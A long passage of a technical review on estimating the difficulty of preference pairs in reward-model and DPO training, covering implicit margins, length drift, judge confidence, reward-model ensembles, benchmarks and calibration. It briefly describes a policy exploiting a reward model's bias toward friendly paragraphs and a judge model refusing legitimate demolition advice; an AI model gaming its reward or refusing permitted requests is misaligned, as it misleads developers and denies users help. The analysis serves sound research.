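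Suppose training shifts the policy slightly towards the general style of the data and raises the log-probability of each token by 0.02 nats (units of the natural logarithm), making each token about 2 percent more likely. The log-probability of a 400-token response then rises by 8 nats and that of a 200-token response by 4. The longer response gains 4 nats more, regardless of the quality of either response.

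With $\beta$ at 0.1, those 4 nats add 0.4 to the margin if the longer response is the chosen one. This is enough by itself to reach the threshold at which Gao and colleagues count a pair as learned. If the longer response is the rejected one, the same drift subtracts 0.4 and makes the pair look hard. A drift of −0.02 would reverse both effects. This error can affect SeRA's margin, the learned step and the validation loss because all three use the log ratio.

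How much it matters in practice is less clear. Ko and colleagues trained TinyLlama on UltraFeedback and found that the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose with their length. Drift would produce this pattern, but so would a policy that had learned that annotators like long answers. When they trained only on pairs with large implicit margins, the link with length was weaker than under any of the three alternatives they tried, including no selection. If length had been the main source of the large margins, selecting by margin should have strengthened the link.

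Gao and colleagues divided their pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss and compared response lengths. The difficult pairs had somewhat longer responses, but lengths in the three groups overlapped so much that length was a poor guide to difficulty. They do list a tendency towards longer responses as a limitation of their method, and attribute it to possible bias in the data. So length probably affects where some pairs rank but doesn't determine the overall order.

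Dividing each log ratio by the number of tokens removes a uniform drift, because both responses then gain 0.02 and the difference is 0. But it also shrinks real differences in long responses. If a single wrong digit accounts for a difference of 3 nats, the margin per token is 0.3 in a 10-token answer and 0.0075 in a 400-token answer, even though the mistake is equally bad in both.

### The margin between verdict tokens

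Some reward models don't score responses separately. A judge-style reward model reads the prompt and both responses together and writes its verdict, A or B. The model gives each letter a probability before it writes one, and the gap between the two probabilities shows how sure it is. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, define the confidence score as

$$c(x) = \lvert \log P_\theta(\text{A} \mid x) - \log P_\theta(\text{B} \mid x) \rvert,$$

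where $x$ now includes both responses. If the model gives A a probability of 0.90 and B a probability of 0.10, the score is 2.2. It takes no computation beyond the verdict itself. It also comes from a single token, so drift can't pile up over a long response, although the judge may of course prefer long responses.

The score is available before any preference training, because it only requires a language model that can follow an instruction to compare two responses. Zhu and colleagues examined the score with Qwen3-14B, the base for their own model, and found that more confident judgments were more often correct on general, coding and mathematics data.

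They use the score to save computation, not to select training pairs. If the score is at least 5, which corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1, the model's first verdict stands. Otherwise the model writes a short reflection and gives a second verdict. On RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, accuracy was 74.8 percent without reflection, 84.2 percent with reflection on every comparison, and 81.9 percent with reflection only when the score was below 5. The last two figures differ by 2.3 points because reflection would also have corrected some first verdicts that the model was very sure of, which the score doesn't flag.

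Ranking training pairs this way would raise two further problems. First, the scores became smaller overall when Zhu and colleagues trained their model, so a threshold chosen before training doesn't mean the same thing afterwards. Second, the same pair can look easy or hard depending on the order of the responses. If a judge favours the better response by 1 nat and whichever response comes first by 2 nats, its verdict is right with a score of 3 when the better response comes first, but wrong with a score of 1 when it comes second. *CAMEL* includes an instruction in the prompt to ignore the order, but that may not be enough. Judging the pair in both orders and averaging the signed log-odds for the better response gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is the judge's preference with the effect of order removed.

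### Ten reward models on the same data

The ten reward models that Wang and colleagues trained in 2024 supply a second signal besides their average margin. Each model saw the same pairs in a different random order, so the ten margins for a pair differ somewhat, and their standard deviation measures by how much:

$$\hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}(d_i - \hat\mu)^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the signed margin under model $i$ and $\hat\mu$ is the average of the ten. The standard deviation, or spread, looks like a natural measure of difficulty, since the models should disagree most about the pairs that are hardest to judge. In fact they disagreed least about those. When Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by mean margin into 20 groups, the spread formed a U shape. It was low and stable in the middle and rose towards both ends. Three of their examples follow the same pattern:

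| Pair | Mean margin | Spread | Mean divided by spread |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| How to study for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | −7.8 |
| An outdoor running routine | 0.0027 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 | 9.3 |

The ten models can't have had a clear common view of the running routine, even though it has the smallest spread of the three pairs. No number in a set of ten can lie more than three standard deviations from the set's mean, and the mean gaps for the study and address pairs are further than that from zero. All ten models must therefore have ranked the study pair against its label and the address pair in line with its label, differing only on the size of the gap.

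Wang and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble agreeing on strong preferences and serious errors, and that very clear pairs may contain simple patterns that are not robust. Part of the disagreement may arise simply because large margins leave more room to differ than small ones. Dividing the mean margin by its spread corrects for this and shows how reliable the margin's sign is, which is more useful for finding doubtful labels.

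Even then, the ten models share most of their weaknesses. They differ only in the order of their training data, so a misleading pattern in the data affects all of them, and their agreement doesn't rule it out. The method also needs ten full training runs and holds out none of the training pairs. The six half-data copies of Gao and colleagues also give several scores per pair, from which a spread could be computed. Training them takes about as much compute as three full runs, and every pair is held out when it is scored.

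## Scores from an off-the-shelf reward model

A developer who doesn't want to train extra copies of a model can take difficulty scores from a reward model that somebody else has already trained. The scores are available before training starts, so there is no cold start, and one pass over the data is enough. The usual procedure is:

1. Choose a reward model, often from a public leaderboard.
2. Use it to score the chosen and the rejected response of every pair.
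3. Subtract the rejected score from the chosen score, and either keep the sign (the signed margin) or drop it (the reward distance).
4. Rescale the results if they have to be compared with something else.
5. Sort the pairs.

Lin and colleagues use the distance. They rescale it to run from 1 to 9 to compare it with human confidence scores, which rise as the distance does. Deng and colleagues use the signed margin. They first remove pairs with extreme values, then train on the pairs at the top of the ranking. They compare the result with training on pairs from the bottom and with training on a random sample of pairs with margins between −1 and 1.

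Linear rescaling preserves the order of the distances, but an outlier can make a fixed threshold unreliable. For example, distances of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 40 become 1, 1.1, 1.3, 1.7 and 9 on a linear scale from 1 to 9. The outlier compresses the other four into a narrow range, so they all count as hard under a rule such as "everything below 3 is hard".

### Four reward models and a leaderboard

Four reward models recur in this literature, and only two of them owe their place to a leaderboard.

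| Reward model | Who ranked pairs with it | Form of the margin | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextEval-Llama3.1-70B | Lin and colleagues | Distance | Top generative model on RewardBench at the time |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Deng and colleagues | Signed | Best model of its size on RewardBench |
| ArmoRM | Huang and colleagues | Distance | It had labelled the dataset |
| PairRM | Huang and colleagues, in a side experiment | Distance | It had labelled another version of the dataset |

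The Skywork model is a scalar reward model, like the one Stiennon and colleagues built, and outputs one number per response. A generative reward model such as TextEval is a language model that writes its judgment as text, either naming the better response or rating each response separately. Naming the better response gives no margin unless the developer also reads the probabilities of the verdict tokens, as *CAMEL* does. Ratings give a margin, but a coarse one. Two whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 can differ by only ten amounts, 0 through 9, so many pairs in a dataset of 60,000 will have the same margin.

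The method used to get a score from a generative model strongly affects its accuracy. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tried four methods with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its accuracy on pairs ranged from 43.8 to 66.8 percent. Rating each response separately gave the lowest accuracy, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, probably because their formula counts ties as mistakes.

RewardBench, the leaderboard behind the first two choices, measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher. This accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, while a difficulty ranking depends on its size. If one reward model gives three pairs margins of 0.2, 1 and 5, and another gives them 5, 1 and 0.2, both have perfect accuracy on those pairs but rank their difficulty in opposite orders.

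Deng and colleagues took pairs selected for their large margins under a strong reward model and scored them with a second reward model that did about equally well on RewardBench. Many of the pairs were ambiguous by the second model's scores. Two reward models with similarly high RewardBench scores can therefore disagree about which pairs are hard.

### How far accuracy carries over

Newer benchmarks give lower figures even for accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished questions from real users. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from the format, because the original compares one good response with one bad one, while most of the new benchmark compares one good response with three bad ones. A reward model that scores the good response higher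 in 90 percent of single comparisons would score it above all three bad ones only 73 percent of the time if its mistakes were independent. So the drop alone doesn't show that reward models fail on new prompts.

The differences between domains are more informative. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from the same family as the model Deng and colleagues used, scored 96.2 percent at recognizing off-topic answers and 93.3 percent on safety, but only 62.8 percent on mathematics and 42.5 percent on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". On a dataset full of such instructions, its margins would be poor evidence of how hard a pair is, regardless of its average score.

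Zhou and Li tested whether reward models adjust to what a particular user asks for. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, such as terse and formal or chatty and long. The language models then wrote a separate prompt to suit each response. For example, one response about armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, and another suits a request for an explanation to give teenagers at a safety workshop.

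For any two of the four responses, this design includes one prompt under which the first should win and one under which the second should. A reward model that always scores the same style higher gets one right and the other wrong, so its accuracy is 50 percent. The best of the 24 models reached 69.97 percent, which equals the score of a model that ranks by the prompt in 40 percent of comparisons and by a fixed style preference in the other 60. The older Skywork model's 64.66 percent corresponds to ranking by the prompt in 29 percent of comparisons.

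Four reward models appear in the published results of both benchmarks:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 (%) | RMGAP, pairs (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 68.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 70.0 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 67.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 64.7 |

The two benchmarks agree on the bottom of this short list but not on the top. RMGAP is also deliberately hard. Its prompts spell out stylistic wishes that users often leave unstated, so ordinary preference data should be easier for these models. People checked only a fifth of RMGAP's material.

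It is less settled whether benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness. Malik and colleagues report a strong correlation between their benchmark scores and results when a reward model picks the best of several responses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests preferences of individual users, reports much weaker rank correlations for its own scores, at 0.26 with results from this kind of selection and 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning. For two other personalized benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. All these values are multiples of 1/35, which is what a ranking of only six models produces, so none of them is precise. Both papers test reward models as selectors or training targets, not as tools for sorting pairs by difficulty, for which good accuracy is at most a precondition.

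### Scale and calibration

Reward models do not share a common scale for their scores. Multiplying every score by ten turns a margin of 1 into a margin of 10 but leaves the accuracy and the order of the pairs unchanged. The band from −1 to 1 that Deng and colleagues used for near-ties fits their Skywork model but would mean something else for ArmoRM. Percentiles avoid this problem, but they label a fixed share of every dataset as hard.

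Score gaps may not be comparable across prompts, because a reward model can spread its scores more widely on some prompts than on others. Subtracting one score from the other removes any offset shared by all answers to a prompt, but it doesn't correct for this difference in spread. For example, a reward model trained on thousands of refusals may separate a refusal from a harmful answer by 9 points, but separate two answers to a multiplication problem by only 0.1 because it can't multiply. People would be equally sure of both labels, yet ranking the pairs together by score gap would make the multiplication pair look like a near-tie.

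Malik and colleagues included one test of margin size, with 102 questions that each have several correct answers. If the question is to name a color of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above any wrong answer. Part of the test score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which ranks second overall in the table above, got 72.9 on this test, slightly less than the older Skywork model's 74.1. For choosing a model to measure margins, this column is more useful than the average.

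Margins also may not match Bradley-Terry probabilities. To check, a developer can take pairs from the target dataset with trustworthy human labels, group them by margin, and count how often people prefer the higher-scoring response. Suppose they do so 60 percent of the time when the margin is 1, where the formula predicts 73 percent. A 60 percent preference corresponds to a margin of about 0.4, so the scores are stretched by a factor of 2.5. If the same factor applies to all pairs, dividing the margins by it corrects the probabilities, and the ranking of pairs by difficulty was already correct. If the factor is 2.5 for safety questions and 1 for mathematics, the ranking is wrong because it puts safety pairs too far towards the easy end.

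Deng and colleagues mention this kind of estimate in a footnote but consider it difficult without well-defined preference labels. They use a straight line instead:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid m) \approx \frac{\min(\max(m, L), U) - L}{U - L}.$$

Margins below $L$ count as $L$ and margins above $U$ count as $U$, which limits the effect of outliers. They set $L$ to −2 and $U$ high enough that only a few pairs exceed it. If $U$ were 10, a margin of 0 would become a "probability" of 0.17 and a margin of 4 would become 0.50, while Bradley-Terry gives 0.50 and 0.98. This is harmless for ranking pairs by one reward model, since the rescaling never reverses the order of two pairs. But the output is a rescaled margin and doesn't estimate the chance that a label is correct.

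### Unfamiliar preferences and a taste for length

A reward model's calibration on one dataset is a poor guide to its calibration on another. Deng and colleagues selected the 2,000 pairs with the largest Skywork reward margins from each of several datasets, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on them, and had GPT-4 judge the results. On the summarization data, this selection scored 66.25 percent, compared with 46.50 percent for a random one. On Anthropic's HH data, it scored slightly below random, at 82.25 percent compared with 84.25 percent. They attribute the HH result to the reward model's unfamiliarity with the preferences in that dataset.

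Two points on 400 test prompts is a difference of eight prompts, which could be chance. More notably, a gain of almost 20 points on one dataset disappeared on another. The reward model's ranking still put much of the worst HH data at the bottom, since training on the pairs with the most negative margins gave only 69.75 percent.

Large margins on new data don't guarantee that a reward model is accurate. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares reward models trained on different datasets and tested on UltraFeedback. Those trained on HH and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, produced reasonably large margins but were less accurate than one trained on SHP, another set of human preferences. The paper explains this by connectivity, a measure of how well the training comparisons cover the test comparisons. A reward model can score two responses far apart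 because of features that mattered in its training data but matter little in the new data.

Length is the obvious candidate for such a feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a reward model may learn length as a useful predictor of preference, and that high accuracy on held-out data can hide systematic failure on a subgroup of prompts. It gives no measurements, but a hypothetical example shows how this could distort a difficulty ranking. If a reward model adds 0.005 points per token, two equally good responses that differ by 200 tokens have a distance of 1, so a tie looks fairly clear. If the shorter response is better by 1 point, the length bonus cancels its lead and a clear pair looks like a tie. An easy-to-hard curriculum built on these distances would begin with pairs in which the longer response wins, so it would first teach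 the model to favor length, which a developer would want to avoid.

Length can distort implicit margins in the same direction as an outside reward model's scores, so agreement between that model and the policy in training doesn't rule out length bias.

### When the scorer wrote the labels

In many recent datasets a reward model chose the labels. For the PairRM-labelled versions of UltraFeedback, a language model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the one with the highest PairRM score became the chosen response and the one with the lowest score the rejected response. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and a reward model with a weakness for friendly paragraphs scores five answers as follows:

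| Answer | Score |
|---|---:|
| A warm paragraph about Sydney | 3.1 |
| A paragraph about Canberra | 2.4 |
| Two sentences naming Canberra | 1.9 |
| One sentence naming Canberra | 1.2 |
| "Canberra" | −0.6 |

The paragraph about Sydney becomes the chosen response and "Canberra" the rejected one. When a developer later uses the same reward model to look for bad labels, the signed margin is 3.1 − (−0.6) = 3.7. Every margin in the dataset is positive, because the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as chosen, so a filter that removes negative margins removes no pairs. A filter that keeps the pairs with the largest margins will keep this one, because 3.7 is the largest margin obtainable from these five answers. The data that Huang and colleagues used contains a real case, in which ArmoRM scored the wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one.

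Picking the highest- and lowest-scored responses also makes responses of similar quality look far apart. If all five responses were equally good and the reward model's scores contained random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest and lowest scores would differ by 2.3 on average, compared with 1.1 for two responses picked at random. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 2.3 implies a 91 percent chance that the higher-scored response is better, even though the gap here comes entirely from error.

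Scoring the pairs with a second reward model makes negative margins possible again. Deng and colleagues do this by using the Skywork model to score pairs labeled by PairRM. The second model helps more when its mistakes differ more from the first model's. If it had the same bias toward friendly paragraphs, it would confirm the label on the Australian pair.

The same problem recurs if the reward model also grades the finished policy. A policy that has learned to answer with a paragraph about Sydney would score 3.1 instead of its earlier −0.6, and the developer would record an improvement of 3.7 points. Lin and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, and Qi and colleagues avoid this in their main experiments by having GPT-4 or GPT-4o compare the policies' responses. These judges have biases of their own, but they weren't used to rank the training data.

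### A ranking that ignores the learner

Even a perfect outside reward model would measure only the difference in quality between two responses. It would rank pairs the same way whether the policy has 2 billion parameters or 32 billion, and both before and after training. So it can't show whether the multiplication pair is too hard for a given policy.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the match between reward model and policy matters. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can work significantly worse when the reward model and the policy come from different base models, even if the reward model ranks high on the benchmark. They used the reward model as a training target, so the result may not transfer to sorting pairs. But it suggests that the best reward model in general may not be the best one for a given policy.

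Qi and colleagues use an outside scorer that is more like a model in training, the aligned Llama 3 model LLaMA3-iterative-DPO-final. They use its implicit margins to choose data for another Llama model and for a Gemma reward model. Scoring a pair takes four forward passes, because both responses go through the aligned model and its reference model.

These margins reflect what Llama 3 learned in someone else's training run. A pair can have a small margin because its responses are close, because that run never covered the topic, or because Llama 3 couldn't do the task. We can infer little about Gemma from the last two. Qi and colleagues report that the method works with different scoring models. This suggests that the choice among aligned scorers isn't critical, but it doesn't show that any of their scores track which pairs are hard for the target model.

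A DPO model may also rank pairs less accurately than a dedicated reward model. In tests by Zhou and Li, a Tulu 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters ranked 62.7 percent of pairs correctly, while a DPO policy of the same family and size ranked 55.4 percent correctly, not far above guessing. On data like that, about 45 percent of the DPO policy's margins would have the wrong sign. A method that selects the lowest margins first, as Qi and colleagues' does, would then fill its selection with pairs the policy had misranked.

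Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the selected data may inherit the biases of a poorly aligned scorer. Those biases can themselves come from an earlier reward model. Their scorer's name refers to iterative DPO, in which an outside reward model usually labels the policy's responses in each round. The finished policy's implicit margins then carry that reward model's preferences, including any preference for longer responses, into the next dataset. The developer who uses these margins may never have seen the reward model's scores.

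## Do the signals track labelling accuracy?

A developer can use a difficulty estimate to decide how far to trust labels only if labellers make more mistakes on the pairs it ranks as hard. A direct test would sort pairs by the estimate and count the labelling mistakes at each level. Lin and colleagues ran a similar test in a preliminary study for *Curriculum-RLAIF*, and they rely on its results in the rest of the paper.

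### Three curves against human confidence

The study took the annotators' confidence scores in OpenAI's summarization data as the true measure of difficulty. Lin and colleagues drew 500 random pairs at each of the scores 2, 4, 6 and 8, and plotted three quantities against the score:

- the labelling accuracy of LLaMA-3.3-70B, which picked the better summary in each pair (guessing would give 50 percent);
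- the reward accuracy of a reward model built on LLaMA-3-8B and trained with conventional RLAIF;
- the reward distance from TextEval-Llama3.1-70B.

All three rise with human confidence. Lin and colleagues conclude that hard pairs have more label noise, that conventionally trained reward models generalize poorly to them, and that the reward distance can substitute for human judgments of difficulty.

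Only the third curve tests a difficulty signal. The other two show that human confidence predicts machine mistakes, which doesn't help a developer whose data has no confidence scores. That developer would need a curve of labelling accuracy against reward distance, which the study doesn't include. We can't infer it from the other curves either. If distance correlates at 0.6 with confidence, and confidence correlates at 0.6 with correct labelling, the correlation between distance and correct labelling can still be anything from −0.28 to 1. It is probably positive, since a real gap in quality would raise all three, but we don't know how large it is.

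The labelling curve is also partly a product of its yardstick. "Accuracy" here means agreement with a human label, and that label is itself less reliable when the annotator was unsure. Write $a$ for the chance that LLaMA picks the better summary and $h$ for the chance that the annotator does. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$ah + (1-a)(1-h).$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.85 at every level, while $h$ is 0.95 for confident annotators and 0.60 for unsure ones. Measured accuracy then falls from about 82 percent to 57 percent, even though LLaMA is equally accurate on hard and easy pairs. In reality, LLaMA is very probably worse on the hard pairs, but the curve mixes its mistakes with the annotators'. The same is true of the reward model's curve.

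Lin and colleagues report a reward accuracy of 0.89 on summarization for an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with their curriculum, compared with 0.82 for the conventional one. But with 72 percent agreement between annotators, even a model that always picked the better summary would match at most about 83 percent of this dataset's labels. The reported 0.89 is above that limit, so the test pairs were probably clearer than average.

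Lin and colleagues describe "a distinct positive correlation" between reward distance and confidence but give no coefficient. Average distances can show a clear trend across four confidence levels even when the signal is a poor guide to any one pair. Suppose the averages at the four levels were 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5, and distances within each level had a standard deviation of 2. The averages would lie on a straight line, but the correlation across single pairs would be only 0.27, and a random pair with a confidence of 8 would have a smaller distance than a random pair with a confidence of 2 about 30 percent of the time.

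Annotator confidence is a debatable measure of labelling accuracy. Two annotators who are equally sure may rate their confidence 6 and 8, and an annotator who misses a factual error in a fluent summary can be very sure of the wrong choice. The study also covers only summaries of Reddit posts, so it provides no evidence about code, mathematics or refusals.

Lin and colleagues did not run the same test on the internal signal, the reward distance from the model in training. In an appendix, they do call that model "a more accurate evaluator of difficulty" because curriculum stages sorted by its distances look narrower, when measured with TextEval, than stages built by prompting a model for better and worse responses. This shows that the internal sorting agrees with TextEval more closely than the prompting does. Because the measurements came from TextEval, the comparison can't show that the internal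 signal tracks human confidence better than TextEval does.

Another plot in the appendix shows that the reward model trained with the curriculum was more accurate than the conventional one at every confidence level, with the largest gains at levels 2 and 4. Some of the conventional model's errors on "hard" pairs therefore came from how it was trained rather than from the pairs.

### Accuracy against a judge's own margin

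*CAMEL* includes the kind of curve that Lin and colleagues left out, though for a different signal. Zhu and colleagues grouped a judge's verdicts by the margin between the two verdict tokens and plotted the share of correct verdicts in each group. They first tested Qwen3-14B, then repeated the analysis with six other models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-32B, on five datasets. Accuracy rose with the margin for all six models on all five datasets.

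One of the five datasets pairs correct code with deliberately altered versions, so the right answer doesn't depend on taste. Accuracy still fell at low margins on this dataset, and annotator uncertainty can't explain the drop. The result is also directly relevant to RLAIF, which uses a model's verdicts as labels, including any that are wrong.

Zhu and colleagues report their trained judge's error rates above and below a confidence score of 5. The last column can be calculated from the others.

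| Benchmark | Verdicts scoring below 5 | Error rate below 5 | Error rate at 5 or above | Share of all errors that score below 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RewardBench | 32.7% | 19.0% | 3.0% | 75% |
| RM-Bench | 41.3% | 37.3% | 12.5% | 68% |
| JudgeBench | 66.1% | 42.9% | 22.9% | 79% |

On RewardBench, the less confident verdicts are wrong about six times as often as the others. On JudgeBench, which consists of difficult pairs with objectively correct answers, the less confident verdicts are wrong only about twice as often.

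The score is much less reliable as a probability. A score of 5 corresponds to odds of 148 to 1, so fewer than 1 percent of verdicts at or above that score should be wrong. In fact, between 3 and 23 percent are wrong, depending on the benchmark. A developer can therefore expect the score to sort a new dataset roughly by error rate, but would need some trusted labels to measure those rates.

Some of the confident mistakes are systematic. In one RewardBench prompt, a user asks for the best way to destroy an old building on their own property. The judge preferred a refusal to safety-conscious demolition advice, with a score of 5.62, and reflection did not change its verdict. Reflection would have corrected only 10 of the 61 confident mistakes on RewardBench, but 385 of 877 on RM-Bench.

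An older study used agreement between human annotators as its standard instead of a correct answer. For *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B each compare the same two responses ten times. They defined confidence as the share of the 20 verdicts that favoured the more popular response. Human annotators agreed with each other 66 percent of the time when confidence was below 0.7, 76 percent when it was 0.7 to 0.8, 75 percent when it was 0.8 to 0.9, and 79 percent when it was above 0.9.

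The direction is as expected, but the range is narrow. By the same reasoning as for the summarization data, 79 percent agreement means an annotator picks the better response at most 88 percent of the time. So even where the two judges almost always gave the same answer, at least about one in eight human labels would be wrong. At 66 percent agreement, at least one in five would be wrong. The published figures don't include the number of pairs in each band, so it is hard to judge how much of the pattern is due to chance.

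Zhou and colleagues also compared the judges' consistency with a margin, the gap between the 1-to-5 ratings that GPT-4 had given each response separately. Low consistency was more common where the gap was small. The benchmark excludes the clearest pairs, those with a gap of 2.5 or more, which may make the relationship look weaker than it is.

Zhou and colleagues then gave high-confidence pairs more weight when scoring reward models. This raised every model's pairwise score by 2 to 5 points. But although the confidence measure tracked human agreement, the new scores were no better at predicting which reward models would be useful for selecting good responses. They suspect that the weighting discounts pairs that only larger models can judge, which makes the benchmark easier.

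### Calibrated margins

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ verdicts, with an accuracy of $\text{acc}_b$ and an average confidence of $\text{conf}_b$.

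Margins can do well on this measure. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on ordinary conversations between users and chatbots, then converts the score margin between two responses to a confidence with the formula $\sigma(a \times \text{margin} + b)$. After fitting $a$ and $b$ on half of a benchmark, RM-Bench Normal, it reports an error below 3 percent on the other half. This is good evidence that a margin can carry usable information about accuracy, but weaker evidence about other datasets, since both halves come from the same benchmark.

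Calibration error can be large without suitable training. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests models that give a probability to each possible quality rating. On RewardBench, the baseline, Qwen-2.5-32B, had a calibration error of 26.7 percent and an accuracy of 69.6 percent. One trained version had an error of 10.6 percent and an accuracy of 81.0 percent, and another had an error of 5.2 percent and an accuracy of 90.9 percent.

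For a margin to be a good signal of difficulty, labelling accuracy must differ widely between the pairs with the highest margins and those with the lowest, as it does for *CAMEL*'s judge on RewardBench. A low calibration error doesn't guarantee this. A reward model that is right 80 percent of the time and gives every verdict a confidence of 80 percent has a calibration error of 0, but its confidence can't separate hard pairs from easy ones.

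Calibration over a whole dataset can also hide errors that cancel out. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, are concerned with people who label according to different values. A model's probabilities may be right on average but too high for one group and too low for another. For preference pairs, they divide the margin by a temperature $u$ that the model learns for each group:

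$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{u}\right).$$

With a margin of 2, a group with a temperature of 2 would prefer the first response 73 percent of the time, and a group with a temperature of 0.5 would do so 98 percent of the time. The rewards also depend on the group, so two groups can rank the same responses differently. Modelling groups this way requires knowing the values behind each label. Parappan and Henao get these from annotators' written reasons, expert categories or background information such as age and ethnicity. Most preference datasets don't record this information.

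### Margins where annotators disagree

If margins reflected labelling accuracy, they should shrink on pairs that divide annotators. Whether they do depends partly on what the training labels preserve. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses datasets with several annotations per pair and compares reward models trained on soft labels with reward models trained on the majority vote. If a share $p$ of annotators chose the first response, the soft-label loss for a margin $m$ is

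$$-p \log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m),$$

which is lowest at $m = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. That gives a margin of 1.79 when six of seven annotators chose the first response, but only 0.29 when four of seven did. Under a majority vote, both pairs get the same label, and training keeps pushing both margins up. The model can then learn a small margin for the contested pair only if similar pairs in the data carry the opposite label.

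Most datasets have one label per pair. The loss averaged over the possible labels is the same as with a soft label, so the model can in principle learn the right margin. But with only one label per pair, it has to use labels on similar pairs to infer how the labels would split, and there may be no similar pairs for an unusual prompt.

Even a margin that correctly reflects how annotators split doesn't show why they disagreed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in human-labelled data into ten categories. They found that most disagreements came from causes such as vague prompts or differences in style, not careless labelling. They also found that standard Bradley-Terry reward models and language models used as judges fail to account for this kind of divergence.

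A margin near 0 can occur when annotators are all unsure or when they firmly disagree with each other, as in the earlier contrast between coverage and accuracy.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tries to keep this information by predicting a distribution of rewards for each response. In two datasets with repeated human judgments, disagreement often formed distinct clusters or opposite camps instead of small variations around an average. The model predicted distributions with multiple peaks more often on examples with stronger disagreement. The shape of the distribution could therefore indicate disagreement that a single margin can't, though this result too comes from examples grouped by their level of disagreement.

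A formula in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows what data it would take to tell divided annotators from unsure ones. Code a vote for the first response as +1 and a vote for the second as −1. Let $\mu$ be the average vote across all annotators, and let $\tau$ measure how much individual annotators' own averages differ from one another. Two votes on the same pair then differ with probability

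$$D_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2} \qquad\text{or}\qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2},$$

the first for two different annotators and the second for one annotator asked twice. The gap between them is $\tau/2$.

If annotators split into two firm camps of equal size, $\mu$ is 0 and $\tau$ is 1. Two different annotators disagree half of the time, but an annotator asked twice always gives the same answer. If everyone were guessing instead, $\mu$ and $\tau$ would both be 0, and an annotator asked twice would give different answers half of the time. Asking more people once each can't distinguish the two cases. That requires asking the same people again, which dataset builders rarely do.

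What counts as a labelling mistake depends on whether annotators are guessing or have different preferences. If they are guessing, their labels are noise. But if they belong to two groups with different preferences, each label accurately records what that annotator wants, so there are no wrong labels for a reward model to detect.

One response is to train a judge to predict how annotators split. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) does this. Where several annotators have judged the same pair, it uses the share who chose a response as the training target. It also describes training rewards that penalize a judge for being confident and wrong. If 70 percent of people prefer the first response, a judge that predicts 70 percent has an average squared error of 0.21 against individual votes, and a judge that predicts 100 percent has one of 0.30. The first judge is better calibrated, but it still can't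 predict which people will prefer the second response.

### Error rates and single wrong labels

In *CAMEL*'s RewardBench results, verdicts that score below 5 are wrong much more often than the rest, but 81 percent of them are still right, so a low score doesn't show that a particular verdict is wrong. A developer who discarded all the low-scoring pairs would lose about four good labels for every bad one and still keep a quarter of the bad ones. It would be better to use the low score to choose which pairs to recheck.

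A reward model's scores can be excellent when averaged over many pairs, even if its verdicts on individual pairs are poor. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Its measures include accuracy on single votes and whether the reward model ranks the 20 language models in the same order as the voters do.

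A reward model can rank language models correctly even if it often mislabels individual comparisons. Suppose it is right in 65 percent of comparisons and its mistakes are random. If people prefer one language model's answers 70 percent of the time, the reward model will score those answers higher 56 percent of the time (0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.30). If people prefer them 60 percent of the time, the reward model will score them higher 53 percent of the time. The win rates shrink towards 50 percent but stay in the right order, so with enough comparisons the ranking would be perfect.

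Mistakes that follow a pattern don't average out like this. *CHARM* (2025) finds that reward models overrate the responses of certain language models relative to their Chatbot Arena standing. A correction based on two language models brought the win rates closer to human preferences and also helped with models not used to make it. In a preference dataset, this bias would inflate the distance whenever an overrated model wrote the higher-scoring response, making the labels on those pairs look more reliable than they are.

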